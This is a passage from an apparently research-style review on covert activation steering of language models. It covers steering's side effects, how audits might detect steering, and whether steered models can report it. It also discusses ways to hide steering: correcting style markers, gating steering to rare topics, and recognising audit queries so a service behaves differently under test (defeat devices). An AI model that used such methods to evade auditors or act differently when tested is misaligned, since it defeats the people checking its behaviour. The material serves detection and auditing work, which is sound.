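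*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what else changes in the text when steering changes a behaviour. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 8,284 questions from 11 datasets. Each question had two opposing answers, such as taking a smaller reward now or a larger one later. For each question, they generated one unsteered answer and eight steered answers, at four strengths in each direction.

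The team drew its list of features from the answers themselves. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and named the differences, producing 1,028 suggestions. A person merged these into 26 features of discourse, such as formality and depth of reasoning. The model then scored the answers on each feature from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present). A person scored 120 pairs as a check, and the team kept the 15 features on which the two agreed reasonably well about the direction of change.

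Steered and unsteered answers differed significantly in 424 of 495 statistical tests (86%) across 3 models, 11 datasets and 15 features. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests for that feature, more contradictory in 91%, and used more metaphors in 76%. They were more repetitive in 61%, mostly because of Qwen and Gemma.

Other features moved in different directions in different cases. Steered answers were less formal in 46% of tests and more formal in 30%. They gave less evidence for their claims in 49% and more in 33%. Steering deepened the reasoning in Qwen's answers but made it shallower in Llama's and Gemma's. An auditor could not use reduced formality as a general sign of steering, because steering makes answers more formal for some combinations of model and behaviour.

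Most of the tests used hundreds of questions, so even a small effect could be statistically significant. The team therefore also measured how consistently the pairs moved, on a scale where −1 means that steering increased the feature in every pair that differed. The averages were about −0.80 for ambiguity, −0.75 for contradiction and −0.37 for metaphor. The first two are very consistent, but the measure leaves out pairs that did not differ, and all three features were rare. Each appeared in fewer than 15% of the pairs in the sample that the person checked, so someone reading a handful of replies might not see a single contradiction.

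Perplexity tracked these changes poorly. Its correlation with the features was never above 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This makes sense, because a vague or casual sentence can be just as easy to predict as a precise and formal one. Adarsh and colleagues tested whether perplexity rises and falls with each feature, not whether steered answers have unusual perplexity overall, so it may still help detect steering. But an operator or auditor who checked only perplexity would learn little about how the style had changed.

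The side effects of steering may mostly lie in features that researchers had not thought to measure. Braun and colleagues found that steering one property of a summary generally left the others alone, except that steering toward toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. But they measured only the four properties they were steering, using automatic scores. Adarsh and colleagues searched for differences without such a list and found them nearly everywhere. Braun and colleagues also found that a simple count of repeated word pairs was more sensitive to moderate steering than their other quality measures, including perplexity.

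*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. The researchers tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

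Steering can damage long answers with little effect on multiple-choice scores. Suppose a steered model has a 0.5% chance at each token of falling into a loop or losing track of the topic. On a multiple-choice question it writes one letter, so the benchmark score barely changes. In a 300-token written answer, the chance that it goes wrong somewhere is about 78%. Many published steering results come from multiple-choice tests, and in those cases the text could start to deteriorate at a much lower strength than the score does.

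### How much of this carries over to weak steering

Steering was easier to see in these experiments than it would be for any outsider. Adarsh and colleagues had a language model score every steered answer side by side with an unsteered answer to the same question. They also had the models always choose the most likely token, which removes random variation between runs. A live product normally picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two unsteered answers to the same question will already differ in formality, length and word choice. An auditor has to find the difference that steering adds to this variation.

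The strengths were also high enough to work. Braun and colleagues tested nothing weaker than 0.5, in an experiment where the topic scores changed little at strengths below 1. Adarsh and colleagues used a minimum of 0.5 for Llama, 0.75 for Gemma and 1 for Qwen, and steered at the layers where the models responded most. None of these settings represents an operator who would accept a weak effect to make only a small change in a few percent of word choices.

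Turning down the strength may not always help an operator hide steering. For most features, stronger steering changed the style more, but the increase in metaphors stayed about the same over the whole fourfold range of strengths. If it also stayed the same at lower strengths, weak steering would leave a trace that is large relative to its effect. The increase must disappear at α = 0, but the strength at which it begins to fall is unknown. Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length, a control that Harabor and colleagues used in their backdoor tests, would show whether the extra metaphors are a sign of steering toward a behaviour or a reaction to any disturbance.

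These studies also steered every answer, without a gate. Suppose steering raises the share of answers containing a metaphor from 5% to 15%, which would be easy to spot in a few hundred answers. If a gate opens on 1% of requests, the share across all traffic rises only from 5% to 5.1%. To see the full difference, an auditor would need to know which topic to ask about. Even then, the auditor would need unsteered answers on the same topic for comparison, because people use more metaphors when writing about poetry than about tax law.

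### Methods that reduce the side effects

An operator who openly steers a model toward safer answers doesn't want those answers to become vague or repetitive, so researchers have good reason to reduce steering's side effects. The same methods could also remove some of the traces an auditor might look for.

Adarsh and colleagues tried correcting the style with a second vector. They extracted a vector for each of six features, such as formality, and added or subtracted it along with the behaviour vector. This returned the feature to its unsteered score in 78% of 11,833 cases. In those cases, the model kept its steered preference between the two answers about 93% of the time and still responded to steering almost as strongly as before. Success rates ranged from 48% for repetition to 93% for judgemental language, such as praise and criticism. Removing a feature that steering had introduced worked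 better than restoring one that it had taken away, with success rates of 96% and 63% for depth of reasoning.

The 78% figure is more favourable than an operator could expect in practice:

- The team tried corrections only on answers where steering had moved a feature from one end of the scale to the other, which it could identify because it had the unsteered answer for comparison.
- It raised the strength of the correction for each answer until the score returned to normal, then stopped. For each combination of model, feature and direction, it also counted the best of three variants of the method.
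- It corrected one feature at a time. Adding formality back to Qwen's answers overturned the steered preference in about 39% of the successful cases.
- People who read 484 of the successfully corrected answers found 74% free of defects, and 16% contained repetition.

The six features did not include ambiguity, contradiction or metaphor, the three that had shifted most consistently. These were too rare to correct with this method, because to extract a feature's vector the team needed at least 200 unsteered answers in which the feature was strongly present. Their rarity also made their shifts the hardest to observe in a small sample.

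Other methods try to prevent the side effects. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength for each input according to how close its activations are to those the model normally produces. The paper reports accurate control on classification tasks and coherent text without collapse. This fits the finding that the best strength varies from prompt to prompt. Another approach, which Adarsh and colleagues attribute to Stickland and colleagues, trains the model so that its steered and unsteered answers stay close on harmless requests. This changes the weights, so it loses one of steering's main attractions for anyone who wants to leave no record.

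Like the GAPS filters, Feng and colleagues' method steers only selected numbers. Without steering, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters answered 70.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering important blocks of activations with an established method raised this to 73.7%, and steering one well-chosen number out of the 128 in a single attention block raised it to 74.5%. Steering a group of four helpful numbers raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful numbers to the group lowered it.

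Each number in the vector pushes the model toward its own set of words. The most useful one favoured "yes" on a question where "yes" was the right answer, while others favoured words unrelated to the task. When Feng and colleagues pushed one number to extreme values, the output settled on that number's words, much as with whole-vector steering. Leaving the irrelevant numbers alone therefore removes part of the side effect.

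These methods make a fixed list of style markers a poor basis for detecting steering, because an operator can correct the markers on a published list. Some markers also shift in different directions for different models. A lack of markers is even weaker evidence that a model is unsteered, especially if the auditor has checked only perplexity or benchmark scores.

But no correction can remove the whole difference while the steering still works. If an operator steers a model to recommend one product more often and removes every side effect, the model will still recommend that product more often than the baseline does. An auditor who suspects a particular bias can measure it directly by comparing how often it appears in the deployed model and in the unsteered one, without knowing about side effects such as changes in formality or metaphor. The difficulty is guessing which bias to measure, and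 on which topic.

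## What users and outside auditors can detect from outputs

Users and outside auditors can look for steering only in what the model returns. Users go by impression, while auditors can run statistical tests.

### What users notice

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from an experiment that gave AI advisers hidden aims without using steering. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI adviser. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others dealt with personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. One adviser tried to help, another had a hidden aim of moving the user toward a particular worse option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

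PNAS published the final version in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how the team set the adviser's aim with a scoring rule in the prompt. The adviser earned 100 points if the user chose the hidden option, 50 for another bad one and nothing for the best one. This raised the odds that a participant would prefer a worse option by roughly 5 to 8 times. Most participants still called the adviser helpful. The table combines those ratings with the preprint's count of people who mentioned a possible ulterior motive.

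| Adviser | Called it helpful (money) | Called it helpful (personal) | Mentioned a motive (money) | Mentioned a motive (personal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden aim | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The researchers did not ask participants directly whether the adviser had a motive, so more of them may have been suspicious than said so. The tactics made people more suspicious about money decisions but did not reliably make the adviser more persuasive, so an operator would gain little by using them. On personal problems, suspicion did not differ significantly among the three advisers.

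Weak steering would probably be even harder to notice. These advisers had at least ten turns of conversation and a profile of the user's personality, and they pushed users toward one option throughout. A single user would have almost no way to notice that a model recommends a product in 55% of replies instead of 50%. However, people spending their own money may be more careful than volunteers making hypothetical choices.

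Warning users that a model may be steered might not protect them much either. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a *Science Advances* study in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the more than 2,500 participants were unaware of the influence, and telling them about the bias beforehand did not stop it.

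### Comparing two sets of replies

An auditor can use a two-sample test, rather than a user's impression, to check whether two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia text for the model to continue. For each prompt, they collect an average of ten replies from the service and ten from a reference copy of the model, each up to 50 tokens long.

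The test then compares replies to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. If both services run the same model, a reply from one should match a reply from the other about as often as two replies from one service match each other. The test statistic is

D = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

Suppose each reply is a single word, and service A says "yes" half the time while service B says it 55% of the time. Two replies from A match with probability 0.5, two from B with probability 0.505, and one from each with probability 0.5. D is therefore 0.005. If B said "yes" 60% of the time, D would be 0.02, so doubling the shift makes D four times as large.

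To decide whether D is too large to be due to chance, the auditor pools the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D. If the real D is larger than 95% of the values from the random splits, the auditor concludes that the services differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on models that they had quantised (stored at lower numerical precision to save money), watermarked, fine-tuned or swapped for another model. It had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the quantised and watermarked versions. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

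Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, that on smaller models the test detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time, so a pass proves little. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to resellers of well-known models, also notes that a pass covers only the samples the auditor collected and does not certify the service.

Short answers can work better than long ones. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own favourites. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each, counts how often the model picks each option and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each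 question, and the auditor combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the strongest evidence.

Miao and colleagues tested whether one model had been substituted for another. Their test was correct in more than 99.5% of audits on four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But substituting a model is a far larger change than weak steering.

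### Log probabilities and near-ties

Some tests detect much smaller changes with far fewer tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The test does this ten times for each of the two services, or ten times on each of two dates for the same service. It then averages each token's log probability on each side and calculates the mean absolute difference across all the tokens. Random reshuffling again shows how large a difference chance would produce.

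Log probability tracking was tested against Model Equality Testing on 290 altered copies of five open models, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. Each method's score is the probability that an altered model looks more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

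Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API returned none as of March 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from output text alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely token, but its answers to these prompts still vary because tiny numerical differences between runs decide which token ranks first. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and the answers stop varying.

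The toy model from earlier was evenly split between "lovely" and "adequate". Steering at α = 0.1 raised the chance of "lovely" to 60% at the normal temperature, and at temperature 0 it would make the model choose "lovely" every time. An auditor who asks three times about an unchanged near-tie has a 25% chance of getting the same word each time. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

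An auditor who has found five near-ties and recorded 50 answers to each can therefore run a check with fifteen one-word requests. This method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models and cost $2.20 a year. Near-ties turned up on about 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One was the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one, which the hosting company Together AI had listed in its public changelog.

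### Whether these tests would find steering

| Test | Requests per check | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 replies of up to 50 tokens | Quantisation, watermarks, fine-tuning, swapped models |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | 10 one-token replies | Fine-tuning, deleted weights, random noise |
| Chauvin and colleagues, near-ties | 15 one-token replies | Same, plus changes on live services |
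| Cai and colleagues, comparison of methods | Varies | Mainly quantisation, alone or mixed with the original |

None of these four papers tested its method on activation steering, so their success rates do not directly apply to it. Steering without a gate should be detectable, because it changes the model's scores for every prompt, including "x", and log probability tracking detected a single step of fine-tuning.

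The cheap tests are efficient because most changes to a model affect all its outputs, but gated steering may not. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, enough for the test to detect. By contrast, the letter "x" is unlikely to open a CAST gate for medical advice or a rival's products, and if the gate stays closed, the log probabilities will match exactly. The small push that a DSAS gate gives to off-topic tokens might still be detectable.

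An auditor might be able to use near-ties on the gated topic itself, if they had found them there before the steering began. This is also untested, because the experiments used very short prompts with no particular subject.

Mixing steered and unsteered replies also weakens any test that looks at the whole collection. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a quantised 70-billion-parameter model with replies from the original. When 20% came from the quantised model, Model Equality Testing detected a difference about 5% of the time, the same rate as when nothing has changed. This happens because D scales with the square of the difference between the two collections. When a fifth of the replies are altered, the difference is a fifth as large as when all are altered, and D is a twenty-fifth as large.

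### How many answers a small shift takes

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has become readier to recommend a product, and keeps asking it a yes-or-no question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers from each service. The 7.85 comes from the two error rates, and the bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the bracket is 0.4975 and the squared shift is 0.0025, which gives about 1,560. The table applies the same formula to gated steering with a 5-point effect.

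| Prompts the auditor sends | Shift in the average answer | Answers from each service |
|---|---|---|
| All steered | 5 points | 1,560 |
| All steered, weaker push | 2 points | 9,800 |
| Random, 1% reach the gate | 0.05 points | 15.7 million |
| Random, 0.03% reach the gate | 0.0015 points | 17.4 billion |
| On the topic, gate catches 90% | 4.5 points | 1,930 |
| On the topic, gate catches 60% | 3 points | 4,350 |

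If the gate opens for only 1% of prompts, an auditor needs about 10,000 times as many prompts to detect steering. One factor of 100 arises because 99 in 100 answers carry no information about the effect, and the other because those answers add random variation that hides it. Sorting the replies by topic before comparing them removes the second factor, so about 156,000 random prompts would be enough. Sending only prompts on the topic that opens the gate removes both.

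The 0.03% in the table is Anthropic's estimate for the hidden Fable 5 safeguard. At that rate, an auditor sending random prompts needs about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, since the chance that all of them miss is 0.9997^10,000, or about 0.05.

Sending this many requests would cost less than an auditor might expect, because one-word answers are cheap. At the prices Miao and colleagues paid, the 31 million requests for the 1% case would cost about $400 to $6,000, and the 0.03% case would cost about $400,000 to $7 million. Rate limits would be a problem, though, and any company would notice billions of nearly identical questions.

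### Ways to need fewer answers

Knowing the topic helps most, as the last two rows of the table show. An auditor who doesn't know it can test a list of candidates. With 1,000 topics, the significance level must be 1,000 times stricter to keep false alarms rare, which raises the requirement to about 4,770 answers per topic from each service. The whole sweep would take 9.5 million requests and cost at most about $1,800 at the same prices. This works only if the list includes the right topic and the question brings out the bias. A sweep of questions about product recommendations will miss steering that makes the model gloomier about a political party.

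Auditors should ask questions on which the unsteered model is undecided. Steering changes the odds of an answer, and a given change in odds moves a 50% probability much further than one close to 0% or 100%. The same change in odds that raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 55% would raise it from 95% to only about 95.9%. Detecting the smaller shift takes about 9,050 answers, compared with 1,560 for the larger one.

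Matched pairs are prompts that differ only in topic, such as two requests to review the same return policy under different company names. They remove variation unrelated to the topic. Suppose that without steering, half the auditor's questions get a "yes" 10% of the time and the other half 90%, whichever company they mention, and that steering adds five points to both rates. If the auditor ignores the pairing, the differences between questions count as noise and the test still needs about 1,560 answers on each side. Comparing within pairs cuts this to about 560.

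Paired prompts also let an auditor test a model without an unsteered copy. The auditor compares the deployed model's answers about one company with its answers about another, and both sets come from the same servers and settings. This makes it the most practical method for an outsider, but it can show only that the model treats the two companies differently.

Log probabilities reduce the number of requests needed more than anything else does. A move from 50% to 55% raises the log probability of "yes" by about 0.095. Returned values vary a little between identical requests, but if their standard deviation is 0.02, one request to each service is enough for the usual 80% chance of detecting the 5-point shift, and five requests to each are enough for the 2-point shift.

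Log probabilities also make it easier to find steering that activates only on rare prompts, because the auditor can test each prompt with one request to each service. The auditor sends 10,000 different prompts once to both services and flags each prompt where the gap between the two log probabilities is more than 2.5 times its usual fluctuation. About 124 prompts will be flagged by chance, and repeating those a few times will rule them out. A steered prompt with the 5-point shift would be flagged about four times in five. This search takes about 20,000 requests instead of 35 billion, but the auditor needs log probabilities from both services, and the unsteered service must run the same weights.

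Chauvin and colleagues' live monitoring would not have caught a shift this small. They monitored 189 endpoints for four months and, to avoid false alarms, flagged a change only when the average difference in log probability exceeded 1.0, ten times this shift. With that threshold, they found 37 likely changes.

### Baselines and innocent explanations

All of these figures apply only if the auditor has a trustworthy baseline. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights to get one. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, only the company has an unsteered copy, and outsiders have to rely on the company to tell them which version they are talking to.

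*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI developers disclose about the models they serve. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report. Six of the nine have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking outright or ban competitive uses so broadly that the ban could cover benchmarking.

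An auditor can record a model's behaviour and compare it with its behaviour a month later. This comparison misses steering that was already on at the first recording, and it also picks up ordinary updates. DeepSeek, for example, changed the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Nebius AI, one of the two that replied, added that it makes changes regularly.

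Quantisation is a common reason why a hosted model's outputs differ from those of its full-precision weights. An auditor who compares the two may therefore find a difference unrelated to steering. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it serves each model.

A mismatch between the two services matters most when the expected effect is tiny. Cai and colleagues compared five models with their 8-bit versions on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and in three cases the 8-bit version scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower. A 5-point bias applied to 1% of questions moves the overall average by only 0.05 points. If only one service were quantised, an auditor who collected 15.7 million answers to detect the bias would also detect the quantisation, which would look several times larger. Collecting more data reduces random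 error but not the mismatch, so the untargeted approach fails even for an auditor with unlimited money.

Auditors also cannot detect steering by checking whether a service's output exactly matches that of a reference copy of the model, because ordinary numerical noise can change the output too. Cai and colleagues ran Llama and Gemma models on their own machines, always picking the most likely token, and compared the text with output from several commercial services running the same models. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly. The likely causes are differences in hardware, software and the other requests processed in the same batch.

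Changes to settings can affect outputs more than noise does. Miao and colleagues found that an altered configuration, such as a different system prompt, could make their test reject a service that was running the right model. Faults can do the same. Chauvin and colleagues describe infrastructure bugs in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. From outside, a bug that makes some answers worse looks much like a safeguard designed to do so.

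Matched pairs avoid most of these problems, because quantisation or a service fault should affect both halves of a pair in much the same way. But a difference between the halves may come from the weights rather than from steering. A model may describe one company more warmly because its training data favoured that company, and Claude Fable 5.2 is weaker at some AI development because Anthropic trained it that way.

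An auditor can combine topic pairs with a baseline by measuring the gap between the two topics on the deployed model and subtracting the same gap measured on the unsteered weights. This cancels any difference between the topics that comes from the weights, and any fault that affects both topics equally. Detecting a 5-point shift this way takes about 3,130 answers in each of four groups, or 12,500 in total, four times as many as the simple comparison.

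An outside auditor can show that a service treats a topic differently from its published weights, but cannot tell from the text which method caused the difference. Gated steering, a hidden prompt that loads only for certain topics, an add-on trained for those topics, and a switch to another model would all produce the same result.

### Services that behave differently under test

An operator could also try to detect an audit in order to pass it. The cheap tests are easy to spot, since few customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask for a random number 250 times. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest host could recognise known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Chauvin and colleagues accept that their method has this weakness, but they argue that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one caught making an undisclosed update.

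Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, borrows a name for such systems from vehicle-emissions law. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and cut emissions while the test lasted. By Ferrara's definition, an AI system contains a defeat device if it meets the following conditions:

- Some property of the input distinguishes tests from normal use.
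- The system's behaviour changes with that property, and neither the model nor its operator declares this.
- The system scores better on the test's stated measure than it would in normal use.

Topic-gated steering responds to a subject rather than to signs of a test, so it is not automatically a defeat device. It could still meet the definition if the subject is common in real use and rare in the usual test sets, since the tests would then show the model at its best, even if nobody planned it. Fable 5's hidden safeguard fits the definition poorly because Anthropic had declared it in the system card and it would have made the model look worse on tests of AI research.

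Ferrara's categories of possible triggers include the format of the prompt, details such as the account or the route a request takes, and cues about who is asking. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, but released a different version to the public. The difference did not depend on the wording of the questions, so an auditor who varied only the prompts would have missed it.

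Ferrara proposes varying one kind of trigger at a time and looking for a change in behaviour that is concentrated on one of them. For a gated service, an auditor could ask the same on-topic question as a bare multiple-choice item and inside a long working conversation, from both a new account and an established customer's. If the bias appears under only some of these conditions, the gate depends on more than the topic. Each combination of conditions needs its own set of answers, so testing eight combinations with 1,560 answers each would take about 12,500 answers from the suspect service alone.

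The Volkswagen case also suggests testing a product in normal use. Researchers at West Virginia University first found the discrepancy by measuring emissions from cars on the road, where there were no test conditions for the software to recognise. For a language model, the equivalent is to send requests that real customers would send, from accounts those customers already use.

How well extra queries make up for limited access depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits, varying the number of queries, the size of the auditor's own model and how much of the audited model the auditor could see. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Measuring a suspected bias with matched pairs is a similar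 task, so an outsider with enough queries should be able to do it well.

A second experiment tested whether an auditor could tell that a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the early hidden layers helped most. Both experiments audited small classifiers trained for the purpose, so the results may not hold for large language models. They do suggest that an outsider who can only send more prompts would struggle to detect an operator who answers test queries differently.

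## Whether the steered model can notice and report it

Because a steered model processes its own altered activations, a user could try to detect steering by asking the model about it. Here, "noticing" means only that the model's answers change in the right way when someone steers it, and implies nothing about experience.

### Concept injection

The standard test is concept injection, which Lindsey tried on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations on some trials but not others, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the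 vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

Another Claude model graded the answers. A hit had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report an injection before using the concept word. The order matters because a model that has already written about amphitheatres could infer from its own text that something is wrong, as any reader could. In one late-layer trial the model denied an injection, mentioned amphitheatres while describing its normal state, and then changed its answer.

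Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, with hits on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made the model agree with everything. Injecting them did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no".

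Correct detections came mostly at strengths 2 and 4. At lower strengths, the model usually denied any injection. At much higher strengths, the concept dominated the answer. With the "vegetables" vector, for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the model denied an injection even though the vector had visibly changed its answer. With the "ocean" vector, it denied the injection and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

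The explanation in the prompt also mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers given under injection suggested awareness of it. If a user thought there was a 1% chance that a service was steering its answers, a yes at these rates would raise that to only about 2%.

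### What a yes is evidence of

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models and added trials that left the activations alone but said in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B both detected real injections in the yes-or-no version, but they also reported an injection when only the prompt had been changed.

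The team then asked the models to choose between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose changed activations, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had changed. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may detect anything irregular and have no separate ability to inspect their own activations. A general report of irregularity could still be useful to a user who wants to know about a hidden prompt as well as steering, but the user's own strange request might also trigger one.

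Naming the concept is harder than noticing the injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested large Qwen and Llama models on 821 concepts and found that they could notice an injection but still name the wrong concept, most often "apple". A version of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also commonly answered "apple" on trials with no injection, so the word looks like a default guess. A user who got such an answer would learn that something had happened but not which concept had been injected.

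There is also evidence of a real internal signal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in open models to two groups of features. The first responds to disturbances in many directions and suppresses the second, which otherwise produces the answer "no". Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, lack this circuit.

Assistant training therefore affects how readily a model answers yes. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Macar and colleagues in which adding a learned vector raised Gemma's reports of detection by about 75% while leaving the underlying computation largely intact.

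*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a case closer to steering that switches on and off. The researchers steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model earlier in the conversation and removed the vector before the model answered, so the remaining trace was in the stored attention values. The model denied the injection, although its inner layers carried a detection signal. An informative prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

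*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a review published on 4 December 2026 by Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, is more sceptical. Shiller reran existing set-ups on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Some models deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI, which accounts for part of the mess. Shiller also tested explanations that require no introspection and concludes that they account for much of the apparent ability. Outsiders cannot test the most plausible exceptions, models inside the leading companies. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and newer Claude models may do better, but Anthropic would have to run the test.

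### Training a model to detect steering

Models that detect injections poorly might do better with training. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven open models to report injections, using 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16. Half the injection examples contained a straightforward injection, and a quarter paired one with a prompt that suggested a different concept. The rest contained random noise or nothing. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU, and the paper then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

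| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The models gave no false alarms on clean trials in this test. In other tests, Gemma 2 9B gave false alarms on 4% to 6% of clean trials when the team varied which token received the injection, and it mistook random noise for a concept 6% of the time.

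### How strong the steering has to be

The researchers explain why detection should be possible with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here Σ measures how much the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt, and the ratio gives the size of the push in units of that variation. A push of a given size therefore stands out more in directions where the activations normally vary less.

The warm-tone vector in the toy model is v = (3, −1, 0). If the model's three activation values normally vary independently with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 2, dividing each component of v by the matching standard deviation gives (1, −1, 0). This has length 1.41, so the ratio is 1.41α. The table shows how often the best possible detector would catch the push at a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean prompts.

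| α | Signal-to-noise ratio | Steered prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 17% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 88% |

At α = 0.1, the strength that gave "lovely" a 60% chance in the toy model, the detector does only slightly better than the 5% it would get by guessing.

Fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly, but with a sharper threshold. It detected 0% of injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. The team treats this jump as support for the formula, but a detector that followed the formula and matched Gemma's rates at strengths 1 and 2 would also catch about 29% of injections at strength 0.5 and give false alarms on about 10% of clean prompts. Gemma did neither, so it apparently discarded weak evidence that an ideal detector would have used. The training data included injections at strength 0.5, so a lack of examples does not explain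 this.

In this experiment, strength 1 adds the whole average difference between activations on a prompt about the concept and activations on prompts about ordinary things such as tables and chairs. An operator who wants to change a few percent of word choices might use a much lower strength.

However, the team trained its detectors on injections at a single token, while live steering would usually act on many. If activations varied independently from token to token, combining n tokens would multiply the ratio by √n, so 100 tokens at strength 0.1 would give as much evidence as one token at strength 1. Activations at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, and a model would have to learn to add up the evidence. Training on whole steered conversations would test whether it can.

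### Vectors the training did not cover

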